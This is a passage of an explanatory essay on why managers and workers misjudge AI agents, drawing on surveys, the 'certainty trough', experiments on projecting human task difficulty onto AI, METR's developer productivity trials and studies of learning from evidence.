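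There is some sign of that assumption in the same edition, where 57% of top executives said AI was widely integrated into their company's workflows, compared with 18% of staff who manage nobody. Both groups were describing their company as a whole, not their own habits, so at least one of them is probably mistaken. Although staff may not know what other departments are doing, they should know what happens in their own department.

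None of these surveys timed anybody, and Section and BCG both sell help with AI. Section's executives also seem unusually keen on AI, since only 2% never use it for work, a much smaller share than in the four-country survey. The reported hours might also omit the work that AI use creates for other people. If an executive saves an hour by sending out an AI-written plan, and six people then spend half an hour each correcting it, the executive can truthfully report saving an hour even though the company has lost two hours overall.

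### The certainty trough

Levie's idea that people far from the work are too sure of a technology resembles an older one in sociology. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998), who had studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, argued that the people surest of a technology are those at a middle distance from it. They use or manage the technology and believe in it, but don't see how it gets made. The people who build it have doubts because they know how much judgement and patching goes into it. Outsiders have doubts too, especially those committed to a rival technology. The title refers to a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, on which the people in the middle are at the bottom of a trough.

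In *The Golem at Large*, Collins and Pinch make a similar claim about science and technology in general. They say that people often become less sure what is right as they gain direct experience of a case.

Executives seem at first to fit the trough well. In Section's January survey, 94% of them trusted AI's contributions. Developers, who see much more of what goes wrong, are warier. In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, the chief executive of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, says that 80 to 85% of developers use AI tools or are considering them, but only about 30% trust what the tools produce, down from about 40% a year earlier. The comparison is crude because the two surveys asked different people different questions, and Stack Overflow's business depends partly on demand for answers written by humans.

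A bigger difficulty is that executives are at a middle distance from AI by some measures but not others. They are close to the tools but far from the finished work. In Section's January survey, 57% of top executives used AI every day, while the June edition found that 37% of all workers did. If distance is measured by use, executives are among the people closest to AI and also the most confident, which is the opposite of what MacKenzie's pattern predicts. They fit the pattern if distance is measured by contact with the finished work. Since the result depends on which distance we choose, these surveys can't really confirm the theory. Trust also isn't quite the same as certainty, because someone convinced that AI is useless is also very certain. A better test would ask developers, executives and outsiders for probabilities on the same questions.

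The trough also describes confidence rather than accuracy, and the people with the most doubts may not be the best judges. Lahsen criticised MacKenzie's idea on these grounds after interviewing and observing climate modellers. The modellers were sometimes worse at seeing their models' flaws than the scientists who used the models, and it was often hard to separate makers from users.

Even people who know what AI models can do may misjudge how quickly companies will change. Few people are closer to the technology than Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. Yet according to Angelo, Altman told Matt Comyn, chief executive of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by now than it has.

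### Staffing decisions that companies reversed

Comyn's bank had already made a mistake of this kind. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised, and admitted that it hadn't adequately considered everything relevant when it decided the jobs were unnecessary.

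The bot may well have handled its own calls without trouble. The bank misjudged how much work would be left for people, which a demo of the bot would not have shown. But there is no public evidence that a demo influenced the decision, and the bank was already using the bot by then, so better evidence was available. The case also can't show how common such errors are, because reversals are more likely to make the news than cuts that go as planned.

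Angelo cites a broader Gartner study of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Of those that had piloted AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported cutting staff, whether or not the technology was producing returns. Some executives may have acted on what they expected AI to do before checking what it had done. Others may have wanted to cut costs anyway and used AI as a convenient explanation, which critics call "AI washing". Executives in the second group didn't make a bad forecast, so a regretted layoff isn't always evidence that a demo misled somebody.

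## How do people judge an AI on tasks they have not seen it do?

A manager who watches an AI agent do five tasks usually wants to know how it would do on fifty others, and has to guess from the five. This kind of guess works fairly well for people. Someone who can draft a good contract can almost certainly fill in an expenses form, because people usually learn easy things before hard ones.

AI systems don't have to learn in that order. They tend to do best on tasks that resemble their training data, whether those tasks are easy or hard for people. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI models that answer one question correctly but give a confident wrong answer to another that looks nearly the same. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that language models that predicted some variables in a dataset well often failed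 on another variable in it.

Researchers call the boundary between what AI can and can't do the "jagged frontier", a phrase from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. AI greatly improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, attribute the losses to consultants misjudging whether a task was beyond the AI. Apart from these consultants, almost all the participants in this research were members of the public recruited online, not managers.

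### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people judge an AI's unseen abilities much as they would judge a person's. Their theory has two parts.

The first way is to judge an AI as people ordinarily judge each other. Each person has an ability $\theta$ in a field, each task has a difficulty $\delta$, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Nearly everyone succeeds at easy tasks, so success at one is weak evidence of high ability, but failure is strong evidence of low ability. For hard tasks, success is stronger evidence than failure.

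Suppose a manager thinks a new analyst is equally likely to be strong or weak, and then sees the analyst do one task:

| Task | Strong analyst succeeds | Weak analyst succeeds | Chance the analyst is strong, after a success | Chance the analyst is strong, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |
| Hard | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

This is sound reasoning about analysts. The trouble comes from the second part, projection, in which people assume that what is hard for people is also hard for AI:

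$$\tilde{\delta}^{A} = \lambda\,\delta^{H} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^{A}$$

Here $\delta^{H}$ is how hard a task is for people, $\delta^{A}$ is how hard it is for the AI, and $\tilde{\delta}^{A}$ is how hard someone thinks it is for the AI. The degree of projection, $\lambda$, ranges from 0 for someone who correctly judges how hard the task is for the AI to 1 for someone who assumes it is as hard for the AI as it is for people.

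Suppose a manager applies the analyst table to an agent after watching it value a takeover target, which would take a skilled person days. The manager now thinks there is an 86% chance that the agent is "strong", and so expects it to copy figures from supplier invoices correctly about 98% of the time. But suppose many of the invoices are poor scans, and the agent gets only 80% right. If the manager lets it process them unchecked, there will be 20 mistakes in every hundred invoices instead of the expected two.

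The second manager sees the agent put the wrong date on an invoice. The manager now puts the chance that the agent is "strong" at 9% and expects it to get only about 15% of valuations right. If the true figure is 70%, this manager will miss out on the agent's most valuable skill because of a trivial error. Both managers did the arithmetic correctly, but they used a table that doesn't apply to AI. In an interview for MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology and Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux said that projection leads people to overreact to "both hard successes and easy mistakes".

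### Testing projection

To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people did not predict whether the AI would succeed. They used 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests. A 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for people.

Researchers paid 911 people to predict how ChatGPT had done on particular problems, and another 222 to predict how a randomly chosen person had done.

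| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success of a random person | 85% | 30% |
| Predicted success of ChatGPT | 90% | 65% |
| ChatGPT's actual success | about 80% | about 80% |

Participants overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. They seem to have thought of it as a very good maths student. As problems got harder, their predictions for ChatGPT fell at almost the same rate as the predictions made by the 10% of people who were most optimistic about human test-takers.

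In the next step, which was closer to a demo, participants saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and then revised their prediction for a different, hard problem. The results imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered expectations by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one, so successes on hard problems distorted beliefs more than failures on easy ones did.

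In another experiment, participants had much more experience before deciding. They assigned 60 maths problems, half easy and half hard, to either an AI or a random person, and saw each result. They then decided who should do ten more of each kind. The AI solved 66% of each kind, while people solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, so the best choice was to use the AI only for the hard problems.

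Someone who projects completely can't reach that conclusion. They treat ability as a single scale, so if the AI beats people on hard problems, it must also beat them on easy ones. The theory therefore predicts that such people will use AI for everything or for nothing.

The researchers tried to reduce projection by changing how they presented the AI. One group of 59 people worked with an AI named "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and appeared to type its answers. Another 58 worked with the same AI described as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the black box group. Fewer people made the best choice with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%). Vendors often give their agents names and a friendly manner, which might make a demo more misleading.

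Using AI for all 20 final problems would solve 13.2 of them on average, slightly fewer than the 14.4 solved with the best choice, while people alone would solve 10.1. Projection therefore does more harm when it leads someone to reject the AI altogether, at least with success rates like these.

An earlier, larger sample gave less clear results. The black box also reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it didn't increase the share who made the best choice. Many participants seemed to have misjudged which problems people find hard, so the researchers labelled the two sets more clearly and ran the experiment again. Senior managers who haven't done their team's work for years could easily make the same error, and so judge the AI by a mistaken idea of what people find hard.

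### Strange mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey picks its reply to each question from a library of answers that people have already checked. When it goes wrong, it usually gives a good answer to a different question.

The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real conversations. The first three were helpful and the last two were useless. Half of the parents saw mistakes that a reasonable person might make, such as answering a question about the best brand of car seat with advice on where to install one. The other half saw equally useless but stranger mistakes, such as answering the same question with advice on brands of baby food.

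Parents' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% further after the strange mistakes. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of those who saw strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it. Those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people, so the result for actual use is much less certain.

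A strange mistake would be a bad sign in a human adviser, but for Dewey it mostly showed that the matching had failed, and users rated the large majority of its answers as very useful. For a manager, a strange mistake may even be better than a plausible one, because staff will notice if an agent answers a question about pensions with advice on parking, but they might act on an answer about the wrong pension scheme.

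### Is projection a mistake?

Most users know very little about how an AI works, so human performance is a natural starting point, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that projecting from it is irrational. Someone who ignored how hard tasks are for humans and learned about each task separately would avoid some errors but might take much longer to find out where AI is useful.

Whether projection misleads people depends on how closely AI difficulty follows human difficulty. The maths problems were an extreme case in which the two were unrelated. They seem to be related in software, where METR's time horizon works as a measure because agents fail more often on tasks that take human experts longer. A manager who projects human difficulty onto AI may therefore do reasonably well when generalising from one programming task to another, but probably not from programming to floor plans.

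People may also be getting used to AI's uneven performance. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested 577 US adults with a tool that turns written instructions into diagrams. Each participant watched ten attempts, in which the tool made one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it produced the right diagram.

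Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids depended little on which diagrams had the errors. People who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid 23 cents and the others bid 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors on simple diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more, so there was some sign of projection in their beliefs but no clear sign of it in their bids.

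Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an odd pattern of errors if it is clear. Their participants saw errors on only one kind of diagram, and a short demo of an agent would rarely show such a clear pattern. But in an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones. Executives who hardly use AI may be more like this group.

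The bids also fell by only 6 cents when the tool made five errors in ten instead of one. If participants had taken those error rates at face value, the value of a chance to use the tool would have fallen by 20 cents, from 45 to 25. Some participants may have doubted their own ability to write good instructions, which would limit how much the tool's record mattered.

### From one answer to another

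When people generalise, they consider which tasks seem related as well as how difficult tasks are for humans. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this on a much larger range of tasks. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, business, moral philosophy and logic puzzles.

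Researchers call the pattern behind these judgements the human generalisation function. Its inputs are a question the AI answered, the AI's response, and a new question, and its output is the person's belief about whether the AI will get the new question right.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Seeing an AI correctly answer a question about a sitcom, for example, probably wouldn't change anyone's view of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore focused on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds.

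The researchers' best program could predict fairly well which pairs of questions would change people's beliefs. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it would rank the two correctly about 81% of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right was correct 60% of the time, and guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The program predicted that people would revise their beliefs 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

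People's inferences about what an AI can do can be wrong even when they are predictable. One of the language models correctly tracked players' positions in a football match after several swaps, then failed a nearly identical question. In another pair of questions, a model got an economics calculation right and then failed at basic arithmetic.

A more capable AI can do worse in practice if its successes lead people to trust it with tasks it can't do. Vafa and colleagues give the example of one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus, but not basic calculus. A user who tries the first may correctly decide to use it only for arithmetic, and it will get everything right. A user who sees the second do advanced calculus may trust it with all three. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the second model will get a third of them wrong.

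The researchers looked for this effect in eight real language models by comparing each model's answers with what people would have expected. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1, while the weakest model scored 0.466. When each wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it might in medicine, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and the weakest model scored 0.392.

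That reversal is small, since people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, compared with 61% for the weakest model. A fairer reading is that people were badly overconfident in every model on the questions it got wrong, and that GPT-4's greater ability didn't help them predict its failures. These percentages are also the program's estimates, not direct answers from people who had used each model.

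All eight models date from around 2023 and are far weaker than today's, so the scores reveal little about current agents. The researchers also expected people's generalisations to change as they learned more about AI. Newer research suggests that the problem persists. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI models still lack some of the abilities that link a person's performance across tasks, including common sense and awareness of one's own weaknesses. It concludes that people's intuitions about how AI will generalise are "dramatically off the mark".

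People also seem to generalise too broadly about how much time AI saves. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people expected AI to save them an average of about 69 seconds per task. It saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no detectable difference on easy ones. A manager who sees an agent save hours on a difficult report could wrongly expect it to save a similar proportion of the time spent on every routine email.

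### One general ability

People may expect performance on one task to predict performance on others even more for an AI than for a person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 online workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. Two thirds of them then saw the actual scores. The researchers chose AI models that were about as accurate on each topic as the people they were compared with, so any difference in how participants judged the two had to come from their beliefs about AI.

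Without feedback, participants expected the AI to beat them by 3 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Feedback closed most of this gap, but after 16 sets, participants still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person.

Kelly and colleagues used item response theory to work out what participants believed about each topic. Examiners use this method to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a test. In its simplest form, the expected score depends on ability minus difficulty, $a - d$. The researchers compared a version with a single ability for all topics to one with a separate ability for each topic.

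The version with separate abilities fitted better, so participants noticed that the AI had strengths and weaknesses. But they expected its abilities to be much more strongly correlated than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. Participants who had seen the scores still expected this. Those with the less accurate AI lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round, including maths and video games, where they had already underestimated it.

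This seems at odds with Vafa and colleagues, who found that most answers didn't affect beliefs about other questions. One likely reason is that a score on 12 questions is much stronger evidence than a single answer. Another is that participants in the trivia experiment followed one AI over time, which probably encouraged them to form an overall opinion of it. A manager in a demo also gets to know one agent.

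*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found a similar spillover between unrelated tasks. Its 240 participants used one simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task typically started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

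The researchers compare this with a rational user who would judge the AI afresh on each task. That standard seems too strict, because an AI that does well at one task may well be better than average at another. But here the spillover was misleading, since anyone who saw the picture task first would see the AI succeed and then fail at grammar. Spillovers can also occur between products. The same paper describes an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. A vendor could therefore lose a sale because of a competitor's bad demo.

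### How far does one result move a belief?

The same experiment also measured how much people learned about the task in front of them. The researchers compared each change in belief with a standard called the Beta-Bernoulli benchmark, which treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a number of past tasks. If someone starts by thinking the AI is right with probability $p_0$, holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen $S$ tasks, and then sees $c$ correct answers and $f$ wrong ones, the belief should become

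$$p = \frac{S\,p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

For example, a manager who starts at 70% with $S = 10$ is like someone who has seen seven successes and three failures. One more failure should lower the belief to $7/11$, or 64%, and one more success should raise it to $8/11$, or 73%. A manager with a less firm opinion should move further. With $S = 2$, one failure would lower the belief to 47%.

Where possible, the researchers estimated $S$ by asking participants what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one. On average, participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the benchmark implied.

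Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same 7,200 trials in *The Belief Update Gate* and found this average misleading. In 67.3% of trials, participants reported exactly the same belief before and after the feedback. When they changed their answer, they moved it by close to the benchmark amount. A slope of 1 would mean that reports moved exactly as far as they should. The slope was 0.49 across all trials but 0.95 among the reports that moved.

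Selecting only the reports that changed leaves out every case in which somebody should have changed their report and didn't, so the slope is bound to look better. It therefore doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly once they pay attention. Biswas and colleagues make the same point and treat the slope as a description of the data rather than a measure of how people learn.

A participant who answers 70% twice may have learned nothing, may have gone from 71% to 69% and rounded both times, or may have been tired of moving a slider after every question. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. But being right from the start doesn't explain why some participants never changed an answer in all 30 trials. The results they saw were just as surprising as everyone else's, and by the end their beliefs were off by about 30 points on average, compared with 21 points for the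 others.

People were more likely to change their answer after a more surprising result, while knowing more about AI made no clear difference. A routine success in a demo may therefore leave a manager's stated probability unchanged, even if several such successes together should have raised it. Comparing beliefs before and after the whole session is probably a better way to measure a demo's effect than comparing them after each task.

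Together with the spillovers, this suggests that people may learn too little from an AI's results on the task they are watching and apply too much of what they learn to other tasks.

### Algorithm aversion

Some research suggests that people react more strongly when an algorithm makes a mistake than when a person does. In a 2015 paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoided a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make errors, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster, a pattern they called algorithm aversion. A single bad demo could lead to lasting pessimism if algorithm aversion combines with the hot stove effect, in which people avoid something after a bad experience and so never learn whether that experience was typical.

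Later findings are mixed. Anthis and colleagues cite research on "algorithm appreciation", in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, and on "automation bias", in which they rely too much on automated advice. Trust also seems to depend on the task. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a 2019 paper in which consumers trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective or uniquely human, even though algorithms often did those tasks better than people. The 2019 paper's field studies alone had more than 56,000 participants. A manager might therefore accept an agent's sales forecast after a demo but reject its equally good assessment of a job applicant.

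Dreyfuss and Raux think projection could explain part of the disagreement. People who see an algorithm fail at something easy would become too pessimistic, and people who see it succeed at something hard would become too optimistic. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Anthis and colleagues found that the difficulty of the failed tasks had little effect on how much people would pay.

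The original experiments also used simple forecasting algorithms, and participants could see when a forecast was wrong. People often can't tell when modern AI is wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites a 2026 finding that unreliable AI advice can make people three times less accurate and twice as confident. Managers may therefore be harshest on agents in their own field, where they can spot the mistakes, and most trusting in fields they know little about. A finance director could reject an agent for a small error in the accounts, then approve it for legal work after reading a contract with errors only a lawyer would notice.

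## Does regular use correct the first impression?

Months of regular use may not correct a wrong idea of an AI agent that a manager gets from a demo. In the clearest test so far, experienced professionals used AI for many hours on work they knew extremely well and still misjudged how it affected their speed. Levie's advice to use AI far more depends on regular use correcting such mistakes, which is plausible because regular users see the agent fail as well as succeed on their own work and have to deal with the results.

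### What sixteen developers believed

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran the test for METR in the first half of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 software developers with an average of five years' work on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. Each developer listed real tasks they needed to do, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each, and recorded their own time.

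Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. At that rate, a job that would take 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, while the developers expected 76 minutes beforehand and believed afterward that it had taken 80.

The slowdown is out of date, since most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet and today's agents are far more capable. The more relevant result here is the gap of 39 percentage points between what the developers believed after using AI and what the researchers measured.

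The measurement seems solid. The tasks on which the coin flip allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, so comparing raw averages would have given a slowdown of 34%. The researchers corrected for this with the developers' own forecasts:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time task $i$ took, $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{T}_i$ is how long the developer had expected the task to take without AI. The effect of AI is $\beta$, and a value of about 0.17 corresponds to 19% more time. Screen recordings showed almost the same slowdown as the developers' own time records for the same tasks.

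The developers had a good idea of which tasks would take longer, and their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They also predicted AI's effect better than outsiders did. The researchers gave a detailed description of the study to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, who predicted that AI would cut the time by 39% and 38% respectively. Knowing the work may have made the developers more cautious, but they still expected AI to help.

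### Why they didn't notice

On tasks where AI was allowed, the developers could stop using it whenever it seemed to be wasting their time. If they had noticed the slowdown, it should have shrunk towards zero. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism probably led the developers to keep using AI when it wasn't helping.

One possible reason is that working with AI felt easier. The developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing instructions, waiting and reviewing the results. One said the work "felt like less effort", and another went on Twitter while the AI was generating code. Someone who judges time by effort could easily think an easier task took less time than it did. But other developers noticed no difference in effort, so this can't be the full explanation.

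A simpler reason is that no single developer had enough evidence to detect the slowdown. Each did about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without, and never did the same task both ways. Even with all 246 tasks, the researchers could only estimate that the slowdown was probably between 2% and 39%, which implies a standard error of about 9 points. One developer's tasks would give a standard error roughly four times as large, or about 38 points.

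Bayes' rule then implies that the developers should hardly have changed their minds. Suppose a developer starts out expecting a 24% saving, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The weight on the new evidence should be

$$k = \frac{10^2}{10^2 + 38^2} \approx 0.06$$

The measured effect was 43 points away from the forecast, so the developer should have revised their estimate by about 3 points. On average, the developers revised theirs by 4, which suggests that their main problem was weak evidence and a confident starting belief, rather than stubbornness. This doesn't prove that they learned as well as they could, because a developer who started out much less sure, with a standard deviation of 30 points, should have revised their estimate by more than 15 points.

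The developers had recorded the slowdown in their own logs, but it became visible only when someone combined them. A manager who uses an agent for a few tasks a week and keeps no log is much less able to learn from those tasks.

More practice didn't clearly help either, at least with speed. Becker and colleagues found no consistent improvement over a developer's first 50 hours with Cursor, the AI code editor that most of them used. At first, only one developer had reported more than 50 hours, and that developer seemed faster with AI, which suggested that practice helped. Then a second developer corrected their reported experience to more than 100 hours. That developer had been slower with AI, and including them cut the experienced group's average speedup from about 25% to about zero. Executives in the four-country survey average 1.5 hours a week across all their AI use, so they would take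 about eight months to reach 50 hours.

### Eighteen years of growing seaweed

People can also fail to learn even when they have plenty of evidence. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) studied seaweed farmers in Indonesia who had grown the crop for an average of about 18 years. The farmers cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, tie them to lines in shallow water and harvest them about five weeks later. They do this many times a year, so they have had far more practice than anyone has with AI agents.

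Nearly all of the 489 farmers surveyed could say how far apart they placed their lines, but 86% could not say how big their pods were, and 87% would not guess the best size. The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers and found that the spacing was already about right but the pod size was not. In the group where they tested a wide range of sizes, they estimated that a typical farmer could earn about 38% more by switching to the best one.

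In a second group, each farmer cut pods as usual, and the researchers only sorted them into small, medium and large. Even there, a typical farmer could earn about 7% more by sticking to the best of the sizes they already used. These farmers paid no attention to size when cutting, so their pods varied every season and they could have compared the results, but they never did.

Hanna and colleagues explain this with a model in which attention takes effort. A farmer can't monitor everything that might affect the harvest, so they track only what they think is likely to matter. If they wrongly believe that size doesn't matter, they don't track it, so they never see the evidence that would change their mind. The resulting loss can be very large even if tracking size would take almost no effort.

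The farmers had the evidence and didn't use it, whereas in the hot stove effect people stop trying something and so get no more evidence. Taking part in the trial didn't help much, although they were present for the planting, weighing and harvesting. Their pod sizes changed noticeably only after the researchers gave each of them a simple table showing which size had done best on their own plot. They then increased their pods by about 7 grams relative to the other farmers, from an average of roughly 100 grams.

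That result is only suggestive. The 7-gram increase was barely distinguishable from chance, and a stricter analysis couldn't distinguish it, but the farmers clearly responded more to the table than to the trial alone. The researchers also talked each farmer through the table and told them which size was best, so some may just have followed advice. Still, only about a tenth of the farmers had said beforehand that they would change their methods if a charity or the government recommended it.

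The model predicts that people will fail to learn about things they can't answer questions about. A manager who has used an agent for six months can probably say which tasks they give it and how fast it replies. But if they can't say how many minutes a colleague spends correcting each result, their estimate of what the agent saves probably ignores that time, and another six months of use won't correct the estimate.

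Hanna and colleagues chose to study seaweed farming because it is an old technology that farmers had had every chance to learn about. They note that with a brand-new technology, people may simply lack information. Managers using AI agents probably both overlook some of what they see and lack information, because the agent keeps changing.

### The comparison disappears

In August 2025, METR (2026) tried to repeat its trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both results could be due to chance, because the plausible ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the original group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one.

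METR doesn't trust these figures, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. One participant admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

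METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. Agents have improved a lot since then, which makes a real speedup even more likely.

The developers' refusal to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, shows that they like working with it, but it is much weaker evidence of how much time they save. After the first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, even though AI had slowed them down on average. They may have valued the ease, enjoyed using it, or been among the few whom it did speed up.

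As agents get better, fewer people do any of their work without one, so fewer can see how much difference agents make. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that experience will eventually make beliefs accurate. A manager whose team has used agents for everything over the past year has no recent experience of working without them.

### Three times as fast, twice as valuable

METR could no longer measure speed reliably, so between February and April 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent said that AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable AI made their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

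The difference between speed and value is easiest to see in an example adapted from one of METR's. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week working as usual, and uses an agent for the other 4 hours to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The week's output would have taken

$$36 + 4 \times 30 = 156 \text{ hours}$$

without AI, which is 3.9 times as long. But if the researcher would never have bothered to build the website without AI, it probably isn't worth 120 hours of their time, and the week may have been only slightly more valuable than usual.

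Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they use its Claude models, and METR cites the survey's finding that 27% of the work staff did with Claude was work they wouldn't otherwise have done. METR also analysed 5,305 records of seven of its own staff working with a coding agent in January 2026. It used a language model to estimate how long an engineer would have needed for the same tasks, and got time savings of 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as an upper limit on the true gain in productivity, partly because people choose tasks they expect AI to do well. Several staff members also estimated their own savings for a few days, and all their estimates were lower than METR's.

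So users don't always give higher figures than researchers. But here the language model probably overestimated how long the work would have taken by hand, and the users worked for the organisation that had discovered the gap between people's beliefs and measured results.

METR's staff also gave the lowest estimates of any group in the larger survey. METR offers four explanations:

- They know about the 2025 trial and have adjusted their estimates towards the truth.
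- They know about the trial and have adjusted too far.
- Their tasks are different from other people's.
- They are less able to switch to tasks where AI would add a lot of value.

METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that explanation is right, hearing about a study of 16 people corrected a bias that months of respondents' own use had not. But the survey can't show this, because nobody knows how much AI helped any of the respondents.

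People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains in value. They may have learned to use it well, or they may use it a lot because they already believed in it. METR tried to check the claims of the seven people who answered ten times or more on at least two questions about value. It could examine the public work of only two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

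The sample is also unusual. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, although METR's own staff and contacts were much more likely to reply. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to finish a long survey about it.

The median respondent to METR's survey put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Respondents expected slower growth over the next year than they remembered from the last one. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would show whether their forecasts matched their later answers. A match would be only weak evidence that their estimates were accurate, because someone who overestimates the gain by the same proportion every year could still forecast their own answers correctly.

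For future surveys, METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, because they may give less biased answers than workers. But managers may be less reliable than workers if Levie is right that they often don't see the work that goes into finishing a job. Both could be right about different managers. A manager who compares the finished work of ten teams may well know more about AI's effect than anyone on those teams, while one who mostly sees first drafts probably knows less.

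### Costs that come later

Regular users also miss mistakes that turn up after they have moved on. If an agent leaves a clause out of a supplier contract in March and the omission causes a dispute in October, the manager may never trace the dispute back to the agent. By then, they will have counted the contract as a success and probably given the agent more contracts to write.

Some data from software companies fit this pattern. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes figures that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. In a 2025 survey, most developers said they felt more productive, while Faros's data showed that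 reviews of their code were taking much longer.

These figures don't prove that AI caused the extra problems. Developers who write more code will produce more bugs even if the code is just as good, though that wouldn't explain more incidents per change. The problems could also be increasing quickly but still be small overall. But the figures do show why individual users could be sincerely wrong about AI's total effect, since much of the extra work falls on other people.

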